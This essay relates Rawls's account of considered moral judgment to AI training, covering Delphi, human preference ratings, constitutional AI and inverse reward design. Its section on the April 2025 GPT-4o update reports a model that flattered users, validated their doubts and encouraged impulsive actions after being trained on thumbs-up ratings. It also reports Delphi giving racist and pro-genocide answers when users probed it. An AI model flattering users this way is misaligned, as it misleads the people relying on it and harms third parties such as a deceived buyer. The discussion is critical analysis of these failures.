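Rawls preferred ordinary, fairly easy cases, and his defenders can say that dilemmas about sharks and runaway vehicles test something else. Few participants have faced such a choice, and being paid a dollar or so for a questionnaire gives them little reason to try hard. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that their scenarios may be too unrealistic to reveal much about real moral judgment. The 99% consistency on lopsided kidney pairs also suggests that people can be very reliable when the answer is clear to them.

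Against this, Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared dilemmas with two standard questionnaires about morality and found similar stability on three measures. So answers to dilemmas do not seem to be especially unstable. But agreeing with a questionnaire item is not the same as judging an everyday case, so this finding only partly answers the defenders.

The argument conflates how familiar a case is with how easy it is. People in these studies don't ordinarily allocate kidneys, yet they were almost perfectly consistent when one patient had a much stronger claim, and wavered only when the claims were close. That suggests ease matters more than familiarity, and the car sale is familiar but not easy. None of these studies gave people the same divisive everyday case more than once, which is what would show how far ordinary moral judgment can be trusted.

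The counter-reply is that nobody needs much guidance on easy cases. People consult a doctor, a priest or a chatbot when they are unsure, and the man with the car presumably asked because he saw reasons on each side. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of several COVID-19 patients who need the only available ventilator, where somebody has to choose even if the verdicts are unstable.

Boerstler and colleagues point out that hard cases are also the informative ones. In one of their lopsided pairs, patient A would gain more years of life, had more elderly relatives depending on him and had waited longer. The principles "most years gained", "most dependents" and "longest wait" all pick A, so even a unanimous vote for him doesn't help us choose among them. In one of the close pairs, A would gain more years but B had waited longer, so "most years gained" and "longest wait" pick different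 patients. If Rawls discards the close pairs because the judges disagree, he loses the verdicts that could help him choose between the principles.

Rawls addressed this with one of his four tests, which returns to hard cases to check principles that already fit the easy ones. Judges who cannot agree about two patients might still agree, after seeing and discussing a principle, that it gives a reasonable result. None of these studies tested that. The nearest evidence is the 2012 finding that the order in which philosophers read the examples influenced which principles they endorsed. If that also happens in open discussion, judges could accept a principle partly because of which case they considered first.

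## Systems trained on people's verdicts

Rawls never put the procedure in his 1951 paper into practice. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington compiled 1.7 million examples of moral judgments about everyday situations and used them to train a language model, Delphi, to predict how people would judge new situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2021) presents Rawls's paper as the forerunner of their method.

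A user types a short description, and Delphi returns a verdict. It rates "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. The team said it trained Delphi on examples instead of programming in principles because computers have trouble applying abstract rules that conflict, and because scientists shouldn't impose their own principles while society disagrees about which ones are right.

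### What Delphi learned from, and how well

The team drew on four existing datasets, whose makers had paid online workers for their judgments. Nearly nine tenths of the examples came from one, Social Chemistry. Its makers took situations from sources such as an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Workers then wrote rules of thumb about these situations, for example that it's rude to run the blender at five in the morning.

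Jiang and colleagues turned about 292,000 of these rules into roughly 1.5 million examples. They rephrased actions as questions, added details of the situation and automatically reversed some judgments, so that a rule about what is kind also produced a false statement that the same act is rude. This helps a model handle different wordings, but the extra examples don't add any more people's opinions.

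Delphi started as an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on general text and common-sense questions. With only 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,400, it reached 86.9% accuracy, against 93.2% with all of them. This suggests that the judgments mainly taught the model which task to do, as a weaker model's labels did for the large models that Burns and colleagues trained.

The best-known figure for Delphi's accuracy is 92.8%. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured it on 1,000 examples that Delphi had not trained on. Three online workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. On the same test, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. The later GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples.

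The 92.8% figure measures the model's agreement with online workers, so a prejudice common among them could enter the training data and then count as correct in the test. Suppose the workers are right about 90% of yes-or-no cases. The model could then be right about anything from 83% to 97% of them, depending on whether it disagrees with the workers where they are right or where they are wrong. If the workers' verdicts define the right answer, the model is right exactly 92.8% of the time.

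### Failures of prediction and failures of the crowd

The team put Delphi on a public website, where people sent it more than four million queries. According to an article published by the Carnegie Council, an ethics non-profit, Delphi classed parents spending $15, $15,000 or $15 million on their children's Christmas presents as acceptable, but $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers out of it. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards visitors had to accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

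Jiang and colleagues list more failures. Delphi rated practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, torturing a cat okay "if others don't see it", and genocide okay "if it creates jobs". It is hard to imagine a group of workers who hold these views, so Delphi most likely failed to predict people's judgments, and its answers are no evidence that those judgments were bad.

Other failures may be accurate predictions of what the raters would say. Delphi called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean. Its training verdicts came mainly from educated white Americans, who might well have said the same. A bad answer doesn't by itself show whether the model mispredicted its raters or accurately predicted a bad verdict. Gao and colleagues drew a similar distinction for reward models.

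The team measured prejudice by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. This made 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and the team counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed with one. The error rate was 1.3% overall and about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as homeless people. When the team reworded the statements to say that people *should* have each right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%.

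That fall makes the 1.3% harder to interpret. A statement that people in some country have a certain right can be a claim about what their government allows, and that claim may be false. Some of Delphi's "errors" may therefore have been reasonable answers to a different question. The 0.2% is better evidence of prejudice, since those statements are hard to read as descriptions of current conditions.

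The test also needed a standard that did not come from the workers. Jiang and colleagues assumed that everyone has all the rights in the Declaration, and they accept that this excludes some people's opinions, such as support for slavery. The assumption is sensible, but a developer who lets the raters define the right answer can't make it.

Rates like these are more informative than a collection of bad answers from the website, because people went looking for bad answers and shared the worst. Such a collection shows that these failures occur but not how often. The 1.3% does measure frequency, but only for short statements about rights, and nobody knows how it compares with the error rate on questions like the car seller's.

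### How much of Rawls is in Delphi

Jiang and colleagues describe Rawls's procedure as presenting many situations to many people and looking for patterns in their judgments, so that individual quirks drop out. They like the method partly because it does not require them to take a view on the nature of morality. If there are objective moral truths, refining common-sense judgments may lead towards them, and if morality is a human construction, the method gives a consistent picture of what people share. This is a fair reading of Rawls, whose paper also leaves the question open.

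But Rawls had strict requirements for judges, and the Delphi project could not apply them. The team took its judgments from other datasets and had no direct access to the people who made them. Nobody checked whether a worker was open-minded or had tried to imagine the interests of everyone involved. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues mention critics who doubt the competence of judges in this kind of research, and answer that people's intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. That stability would partly reassure Rawls, but different groups can agree because they share a mistake.

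The judgments Delphi was trained on would also fail several of Rawls's conditions. He asked judges to look carefully into the facts and hear both sides, which nobody can do for a phrase like "ignoring a phone call". He also excluded verdicts that people reached by consciously applying principles. Most of Delphi's examples began as rules of thumb, so they are closer to principles than to verdicts on particular cases. One of the smaller datasets does follow Rawls in avoiding divisive cases, such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

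Rawls wanted to use people's judgments to find principles that people could state, discuss and apply. Delphi returns only more verdicts, which do not show which principles would explain them. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, a 2022 test of Delphi's moral philosophy, points out that a utilitarian and a deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results, would both say that killing four people is worse than killing one. A model that ranks the two acts this way could fit either theory.

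Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only on people's judgments will pick up their shared prejudices. They say Rawls dealt with this problem in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by letting general principles and judgments correct each other. But Rawls's 1951 paper already let a principle displace some judgments.

Jiang and colleagues tried two corrections. In the first, they picked about 78,000 queries from the public website, many of them about race, gender or other identities, and had at least three workers check Delphi's answer to each. Adding these judgments to the training data cut the error rate on the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. The researchers chose the queries but left the answers to the workers, so the improvement suggests that some of the prejudice came from gaps in the data and not from the views workers gave when asked directly.

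The second correction checks Delphi's verdicts against ten rules, such as "do not kill", which the team took from the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. For each query, a program collects Delphi's verdicts on the situation, its parts and several rewordings, adds the verdicts that the rules imply, and discards whichever verdicts conflict most with the rest. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on morally extreme trick questions and fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. Using such rules makes sense if the workers' verdicts, or Delphi's predictions of them, are fallible. If the workers' verdicts defined the right answer, a rule that overruled them could only introduce mistakes.

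### Describing opinions or giving verdicts

Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is purely descriptive. They designed it to predict what people would say about an act, and don't claim that people ought to agree. They note that Rawls thought a method like theirs could support conclusions about what people ought to do, but say this would take further arguments that they don't offer. They also warn against using Delphi for moral advice.

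Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, reject this account of the project. They argue that any model that generates moral judgments is prescriptive, whatever its makers intend, because a moral judgment is a claim about how people ought to act. They also point out that some of Delphi's judgments are not moral. For example, it called drinking soy milk "bad" if you are allergic to soy, but doing so is unwise and wrongs nobody.

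In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without endorsing them. The comparison would be better if Delphi, like a survey, reported who answered and what proportion held each view, instead of just returning "it's wrong". An answer such as "about 70% of American online workers would call this wrong" would clearly describe people's opinions rather than judge the act.

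How people use Delphi's answers matters more than how the answers are worded. Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to steer a program that writes short stories, picking whichever candidate sentence Delphi rated most morally positive. Other researchers have used it to keep game-playing agents from harmful actions. In these uses Delphi acts as a reward model, and the developers need a justification for letting it choose. The survey comparison can't provide one, because even an accurate report that most people approve of something is not by itself a reason for a system to do it.

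Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality the same way, because an ox has a single weight that anyone can check. Their counterexample is prejudice against Roma people, which is widespread in Europe and the majority view in some areas. They believe such discrimination is wrong however many people accept it.

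Jiang and colleagues reply that averaging many people's moral judgments may lead towards moral truth, if there is any, just as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar is usually closer than one person's guess. This makes the same point as the ox example but doesn't address the one about Roma people, because averaging doesn't remove a prejudice that most people in an area share. Someone can also check the average guess by counting the marbles, but there is no obvious equivalent for moral judgments.

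But the example of the Roma does not show that morality is unlike the weight of an ox. If a majority can be wrong about discrimination, there is a right answer for it to miss, as the evidential reading supposes. The example counts against equating the right answer with the average view, and against trusting an average without asking what errors the judges share. Talat and colleagues need a different argument to show that moral judgments are no evidence at all, because being unable to check the answer on a scale does not show this.

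They come closer to one when they describe ethics as a continuing debate. Societies came to reject slavery because some people argued against the accepted view. A model trained on the opinions of one moment takes no part in that debate, and the people it affects can't contest its verdicts. Jiang and colleagues accept that moral views change and that such models would need constant updating.

Jiang and colleagues have the stronger argument on another point, whether conflicting judgments can form the basis of a moral system. Talat and colleagues had argued that they cannot. But philosophers regularly start from conflicting intuitions and revise them until they fit together, just as scientists start from measurements that disagree. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi does not resolve conflicts in this way. They argue only that disagreement in the data is no obstacle in principle.

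Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, extend their criticism to all models of this type. They add that if researchers want to describe moral opinion, they should compare their models with surveys, fieldwork and behavioural experiments. This is a reasonable demand, because a score of 92.8% on held-out examples from the same datasets doesn't show how well Delphi describes Americans, let alone people in general.

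Their remaining worry is about responsibility. The workers judged particular situations and neither controlled nor knew about the new verdicts the model produced from their answers. Likewise, the raters in the car sale chose between two replies and never saw what the chatbot wrote afterwards. Better evidence would not solve this problem, but a company that releases a system can take responsibility for it.

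### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version.

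OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation of why an update made its model flatter users. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

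OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard tests of skills and behaviour, which don't involve live users, generally gave good results. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to it. None specifically reported flattery, but some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for flattery before release.

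It therefore had to choose between favourable figures and the unease of a few experts. It relied on the figures and later called this the wrong decision.

The favourable figures were weaker evidence than they looked. The user trial measured thumbs-up rates, preferences between versions and usage, but the training had already rewarded thumbs-up. If people press the button for flattering replies, training on it makes replies more flattering, and a trial that measures approval then shows an improvement. The training signal and the trial shared an error, just as the raters Ann and Ben both looked accurate because they both liked warmth.

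Users also judge replies to their own questions. The man who wants to hide the defect in his car can press thumbs-up when the chatbot tells him that he may, but his friend cannot rate the reply. Rawls would not have counted the man's verdict, because the man stands to gain from it. A flattering reply about a user's own plans or quarrels raises the same problem, because the rater is an interested party.

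OpenAI's correction assumes that users can approve of bad replies. Users in the trial had liked the new version, so the update would have been a success if their approval defined a good reply. But the company wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly" and promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also appealed to its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave, which discourages flattery.

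However, a defender of the definitional reading could describe the same events differently. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. On this view users are still the judges, but only their more considered approval counts, much as Sobel's subjectivists count only informed desires. User complaints also contributed to the decision to withdraw the update. Even so, the defender has to treat a thumbs-up today as evidence of what the same user would approve of later, and evidence of this kind misled OpenAI.

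The defender's version also covers only harm to the users themselves. If the man with the car sold it and stayed satisfied with the chatbot's advice, his long-term satisfaction would not show that the advice was right. The reply could still violate the Model Spec, because the Spec's principles include honesty whether or not the user is pleased.

The testers resemble Rawls's competent judges. They were a few careful people who felt uneasy about something a crowd had missed. OpenAI describes them as experienced designers who have "internalized the Model Spec", which makes them good at spotting departures from the document. But their approval can't show that the document's principles are sound. For the same reason, Rawls excluded verdicts reached by applying principles.

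The case is good evidence that approval in a trial can rise while a product gets worse by the company's own standard, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal was the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of each change. One withdrawn update also doesn't show how often this happens. Companies are more likely to investigate a problem that users notice within days, so slower or less obvious changes may have gone unreported.

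### What developers say ratings stand for

In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fitted a system to one group's preferences. The Delphi team was just as careful to state whose judgments it had collected, and released the data without endorsing those judgments. Neither claim explains why these preferences or judgments should guide a system's responses to everyone else.

OpenAI's two accounts from 2025 describe two different uses of ratings. In the longer one, OpenAI lists what its reward signals are meant to measure, including whether replies are correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Thumbs-up data suits the last of these well, since pressing the button is a fairly direct sign of liking. In the shorter account, OpenAI says it starts from the Model Spec's principles and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down to teach its models how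 to apply them.

This second job requires much more from a rating. The Model Spec's principles include honesty, but a user who presses thumbs-up may not know whether the reply was honest, and may never have read the document. The rating is then evidence that the model applied the principle well only if users tend to prefer honest replies. The GPT-4o update is a reason to doubt that they reliably do.

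Developers can also have a model judge replies against written principles, as in constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022. The model compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a principle from a list. In that work, the model's choices replaced human ratings of which reply was less harmful, but people still rated which was more helpful.

An AI judge given the principle "choose the more honest reply" would probably do well on the car sale. It would pick reply B every time, without getting tired or being swayed by reply A's warmth. But somebody had to decide that honesty matters more than warmth here, and the AI judge's verdicts are evidence of what the principle requires, not that the principle is right. Asking the same model a thousand times is also not like asking a thousand people, because a model that misreads the principle once may well misread it the same way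 each time.

### How much training still rests on human ratings

As Lambert noted, many teams now use AI judgments, but nobody outside the companies can say what share of training still depends on human ratings. OpenAI reports that its training mixes several signals, but not how much weight each one has. Before that stage, the company trains its models to imitate ideal replies, some written by people and some by existing models.

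The share of training that depends on human ratings is hard to define. One could say that the final stage of Ouyang and colleagues' method depended entirely on human ratings, because the reward model was trained on them, or that it used none, because the reward model supplied the scores. An AI judge makes the share even harder to define, since it learned from human writing and may also have been trained on human ratings.

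Even a small share of human ratings may have a large effect. The thumbs-up data was only one of several signals in the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI thinks it probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. A developer who uses fewer human ratings therefore still needs to know what the remaining ones are evidence of.

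## What using ratings as evidence demands of training

A developer who treats ratings as evidence has to collect and use them carefully. Some of the rules for doing this come from Rawls's account of considered judgments, and others come from the statistics of error. Common practice breaks several of them.

### Choosing raters without looking at their verdicts

Rawls defined a competent judge by traits such as an open mind, not by the judge's verdicts. Developers don't always do the same. According to Dandekar and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues discussed in 2019 how important it is that raters' labels match the researchers' goals in tasks such as summarising a text.

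The obvious way to get a match is to hire raters who already agree with the developer's team. Suppose a developer shows applicants 20 pairs of replies that his team has already judged, and hires anyone who agrees with the team on at least 16. Five of the pairs depend on how much honesty friends owe each other. An applicant who disagrees with the team on only those five scores 15 and doesn't get the job. The new panel's votes on the car sale will then partly reflect the hiring policy.

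Whether this test is circular depends on the target. If the 20 pairs concern arithmetic, anyone can check the answers, and agreement with them measures competence. If the company has decided that its chatbot will write short replies, agreement measures whether the applicant has understood that decision. The same is true of summaries, at least when the researcher decides what the summary is for. The test becomes circular only when the developer cites the raters' agreement as support for the moral view they had to share to be hired.

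The developer could instead screen applicants for Rawls's traits. An applicant might read the seller's question and then describe what the seller and the friend each stand to lose, or revise an estimate after seeing a mechanic's report. These answers are harder to score than agreement, and the grader's own verdict may influence the scores. The resulting panel might also disagree more, which would make a reward model harder to fit. But agreement that results from how the developer hired the panel doesn't make its ratings more accurate.

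### Rating guidelines

Rawls also set aside verdicts that people reach by consciously applying principles, since such verdicts can't test the principles. Rating guidelines often ask raters to judge in this way. A vote for reply B under the instruction "truthfulness first" is evidence that B is the more truthful reply, but not that truthfulness should come first.

Raters still need guidelines, because without any they may skim or reward length. Rawls's rule leaves room for investigation and reflection, so a developer can tell raters to read the whole question, look up what the repair would cost and think about the people who aren't in the conversation. But telling them to prefer the honest reply would decide the car sale case before they had read it.

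Guidelines also have a proper use, because a developer can test whether a draft guideline is an explication, in Rawls's sense, of verdicts that people reached without it. One panel judges 100 pairs with instructions only about care and fact-finding, and a second panel, which has had no contact with the first, applies the draft guideline to the same pairs. If the panels' majority verdicts match about as often as those of two unguided panels, the guideline fits. If they match less often, the developer can use the mismatched pairs to find which sentences to re-examine.

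### Real cases and interested judges

Rawls's ban on hypothetical cases is the hardest of his rules to apply, because in chatbot data it conflicts with his ban on interested judges. A user with a real case has a stake in the judgment, and a rater with no stake sees only a text.

The best answer starts from Rawls's reason for excluding hypothetical cases, which was that judges should be familiar with the kind of problem and have had a chance to reflect on it. Someone who has bought and sold several used cars largely meets that requirement even if the seller in the question is fictional. A developer would then ask what experience a rater has had and worry less about whether each question came from a real person. Still, people who have to face the friend afterwards may notice considerations that a short description leaves out.

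Developers could also collect verdicts that people have already given on real disputes. Rawls expected to find considered judgments in common-sense morality and in legal procedure. Near the end of *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, his illustration was freedom of thought rather than an imaginary case, and he regarded it as an established result of discussion among moralists and jurists. For the car sale, the equivalent might be small-claims decisions about defects that a seller hid, made by someone with no stake who had heard both sides. But courts consciously apply the law, and the law lets people do many things they shouldn't do to a friend.

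### What a score leaves out

A developer with good verdicts can fit a reward model that reproduces them as well as any set of principles would, but the difference between the model and the principles appears when someone objects.

Rawls ended his paper with seven tentative principles of justice. One forbids denying a claim for the sake of another unless evidence makes it reasonable to expect that satisfying the first would directly and substantially interfere with the second. He applied it to the Inquisition, which defended persecuting heretics on the grounds that they endangered other people's salvation. No ordinary evidence supports that belief, so by this principle the persecution was unjust. A reader who disagrees can say which step she disputes. She might reject the standard of evidence, or look for a case in which the principle gives a result that she and Rawls would both find absurd.

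On the car sale, the reward model outputs a gap of 0.85. The friend can say that he would have voted the other way, but the output includes no reason that he could dispute. The votes don't include reasons either. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a choice between two replies collapses all the criteria into a single comparison, so it doesn't reveal which aspects of a reply are correct. The seven people who picked A may have done so for its tone, its grammar or its view of honesty. Rawls let a principle overrule a verdict, but a reward model provides no principle to weigh against the verdict.

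### Compressing votes into written rules

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, ran constitutional AI backwards. Instead of starting from written principles, they started from people's votes and searched for a short list of principles that would let a language model reconstruct them. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model looks at a pair of replies and the winner, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
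2. A program groups proposals that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one proposal from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each surviving principle to every pair, and the program counts how often the principle picks the reply that people picked.
5. The program drops principles that hurt the reconstruction or that apply to few pairs (under 10% by default), ranks the rest and keeps the top few.

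A language model then reads the finished list and predicts the votes. The team first tried this on invented data with known rules. In one set of 30 pairs, the rules favoured cats over dogs, green over blue and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 87% of the choices with the recovered list and 38% without it, though the team tested the list on the same pairs it came from.

For real votes they used AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons in which four people judged each pair. They drew up lists from 65 pairs, tested them on 65 others, and repeated the test with every vote reversed.

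| Judge | Agreement with the real votes | Agreement with the reversed votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the recovered list | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o without a list | 72.6% | 26.9% |
| Small reward model, further trained on the same data | 69.2% | 38.5% |

The real votes are a weak test of the principles because GPT-4o's preferences already match most of the raters'. It can predict their votes without the list, and adding the list made it slightly less accurate (by fewer than three pairs out of 65). On the reversed votes, which are a better test, the list raised agreement from 27% to 66%, so it does contain information about the votes. Even so, a judge that always chose the opposite of GPT-4o's choice would have scored 72%. The reward model had far too little data for a fair comparison, and Findeis and colleagues accept that one with plenty of data might outperform their method.

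The written list is more useful for finding fault with the votes than for predicting them. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious principles on about 13,000 votes from three datasets. Choosing the reply that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the votes from Chatbot Arena and 58% of those from PRISM, a collection of conversations on controversial topics, and it applied to about 97% of the pairs in both. Choosing the reply with a numbered list matched 73% of the AlpacaEval votes to which it applied. Few raters would defend either rule if they heard it stated, although a long reply sometimes deserves to win because it contains more. The list lets the developer do what Rawls wanted and compare a principle with the verdicts it explains. Findeis and colleagues suggest editing the list and generating new votes from it, or removing the votes that a bad principle explains, but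 they leave testing both remedies to later work.

They also warn that their principles only correlate with the votes, and that nobody can tell whether the raters had them in mind. By Rawls's standard this isn't a defect, since he said that an explication isn't a theory of what causes people's judgments. A more serious problem is that several quite different lists of principles may fit the same votes equally well. Rawls would then have asked which list competent judges accept after open discussion and which one settles new cases, but neither question can be answered from the votes.

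The method is also likely to miss a prejudice that affects few cases. The team found no direct evidence of social or cultural bias in its lists, and thinks this is probably because the datasets were small and the method favours broadly applicable principles. The method is therefore least likely to list the errors that a developer would most want a principle to overrule.

### A list still needs someone to apply it

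In the car sale, "prefer the honest reply" and "prefer the friendly reply" favour different replies, and a plain list of principles doesn't specify which should prevail. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They used six language-model set-ups to recover principles from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena votes, then turned each list into decisions in several ways. One was to have a language model read the whole list and choose, and another was to count each principle as a separate vote and follow the majority.

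The language model and the majority rule agreed on only 73% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The model matched 64.5% of the human votes, and the majority rule matched 60.7%. Some of the model's lead may not come from the list of principles, since a model can ignore a vague principle and rely on its own preferences instead.

Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed 72% of the time about which reply it favoured. One model gave the same answer about 80% of the time when asked twice. Rawls required that any competent person applying the principles should get the same results. These lists fall well short of that, although the judges in both studies were language models, and people might apply the principles more consistently.

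Clifford and colleagues then improved the search by discarding weak principles early and having a model rewrite borderline ones based on where they had succeeded and failed. The majority rule now matched 64.6% of the votes and the language model 65.5%, and the two agreed on 78% of pairs. Agreement between different models about which reply a principle favours rose only from 72% to 73%.

They also proved a result about the size of decision trees, which are charts of questions that end in a verdict. Reproducing a simple majority vote among d principles, where d is odd, takes a tree with at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A fixed order of priority, in which the highest-ranking principle that applies decides, takes only 2d + 1, or 59. Keeping the tree small enough to read therefore favours rules under which one principle overrides the others, whether or not people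 weigh principles that way. However, anyone can state a majority rule in one sentence without drawing a tree.

In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), Dargasz built a system that learns priorities as well as principles. A simulated robot carries a parcel across a narrow bridge. People may stand in its way, and some fall into the river and will drown unless it rescues them. If the robot ignores someone in the water, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and it adds a rule to that effect. Further feedback teaches it which duty comes first when it can't fulfil both. In the first tests, the robot learned duties this way and acted on them.

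The moral judge in those tests was a program that followed rules, so the robot was recovering principles that someone had already written down. Rawls would not have counted that as support for them. Still, a stated priority has an advantage, which is that people can read it and object to it. Dargasz writes in the thesis, for example, that a robot which pushes one person off the bridge to save another from drowning is "arguably" reasoning soundly, and plenty of people would call that a terrible priority.

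### Rubrics and readable features

Other researchers keep the reward model and try to make it easier to understand. They use sparse autoencoders to split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, then get a description of each from a language model or a public database. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a feature for structured, analytical text and another for ethical considerations such as privacy and respect, both associated with human approval. *SparseRM* (2025) lists features with labels such as "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". A developer can learn from these labels what the model responds to, but they aren't principles. A reply could mention ethical considerations at length and still tell the seller to hide the defect.

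Anyone who uses ratings as evidence needs to distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its raters express, as *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does. If both replies in every pair tell sellers to disclose defects, no number of votes will show whether raters care about disclosure. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in six widely studied datasets. Its examples of concepts include "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". To the extent that votes depend on layout, they are weak evidence about more important qualities.

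A rubric comes closer to a set of principles. It lists criteria for a reply and gives each a weight, and a judge model decides which criteria the reply meets. For the car sale, a rubric might give one point for answering the question, three for taking account of the friend's interests and one for a friendly tone. Reply A would get two points and reply B four, so B would win although seven out of ten raters prefer A. Anyone who thinks three points is too many can dispute that weight. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that, on standard tests, rubric-based judgments agreed with human preferences better than strong single-score reward models did.

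But many of these systems write a new rubric for every request, as *CDRRM* (2026) and *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describe. Rawls saw no gain in a separate principle for every case, and a program that writes one rubric for selling a car and another for selling a bicycle could contradict itself without anyone noticing. The rubrics also reproduce the raters' mistakes. The second system's training rewards the rubric writer and the judge for predicting people's choices, so if people choose the warmer reply, a good rubric by that measure will award points for warmth. A reader can at least see that criterion in the rubric and remove it.

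### Keeping the target uncertain

Treating ratings as evidence also means staying unsure about what they are evidence of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, worked out a way to do this for systems whose designers write the reward by hand. Designers choose a reward with certain situations in mind, and it may lead to bad behaviour in situations they never considered, such as a new type of terrain. In their method, the system therefore treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

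The calculation uses Bayes' rule. For each possible true reward r, given the stated reward s:

P(r given s) is proportional to P(s given r) × P(r)

P(r) is how likely r seemed beforehand. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the core assumption behind the other factor, that a designer is likely to state s if a system that follows s scores well on the true reward in the training environment.

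Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot in a yard with paving and grass. The stated reward deducts one point per step and nothing extra for ice, because the yard has none. The robot would behave the same way in the yard whatever the true penalty for ice, so the stated reward gives no evidence about that penalty, and the robot keeps its earlier beliefs. Suppose it believes there is a 2% chance that the penalty is 100 points, because a fall would wreck it, and a 98% chance that there is no penalty. Taking an icy short cut that saves five steps then gains 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3 points on average. A robot that goes by the average will take the short cut, and so will one that follows the stated reward literally.

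Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their systems plan in a risk-averse way instead. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several versions of this, one of which plans for the worst case. Under that version, the robot compares a possible loss of 95 points with a gain of 5, and goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report experiments suggesting that risk-averse planning can reduce the harmful side effects of a badly specified reward.

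With ratings, the pairs that people compared correspond to the yard. If raters saw only advice about dents and scratches, their votes give almost no evidence about advice on brakes, however confident the reward model's score looks. A developer who followed the method would keep the chatbot from optimising hard for that score on such questions.

The method assumes that the designer implicitly knows what he wants and that the stated reward works in the training situations, so it has no defence against a mistake in those situations. For example, a preference for warm replies that ran through every rated pair would look like a reward that works. The method can also consider only the true rewards that somebody has thought to include. Finally, it is about what the designer wants, which leaves open whether those preferences are right. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which also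 treats the true reward as unknown and the proxy as an approximation to it, explicitly says that the true reward expresses the designer's preferences.

Caution also has a greater downside for a chatbot than for a robot. The robot can take a longer route, but if a chatbot declines to answer, the seller has to decide alone and may hide the defect.

### Reward models that admit doubt

A developer can estimate a reward model's uncertainty by training several models on the same ratings and comparing their scores. Suppose five models score one reply 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8, and another reply 4.0, 0.5, 3.5, −1.0 and 5.0. The second has the higher average, 2.4 against 2.0. A cautious developer would train on the lowest score for each reply, 1.8 and −1.0, which favours the first. In the earlier work that Aouad and colleagues cite, this kind of scoring reduced overoptimisation without eliminating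 it.

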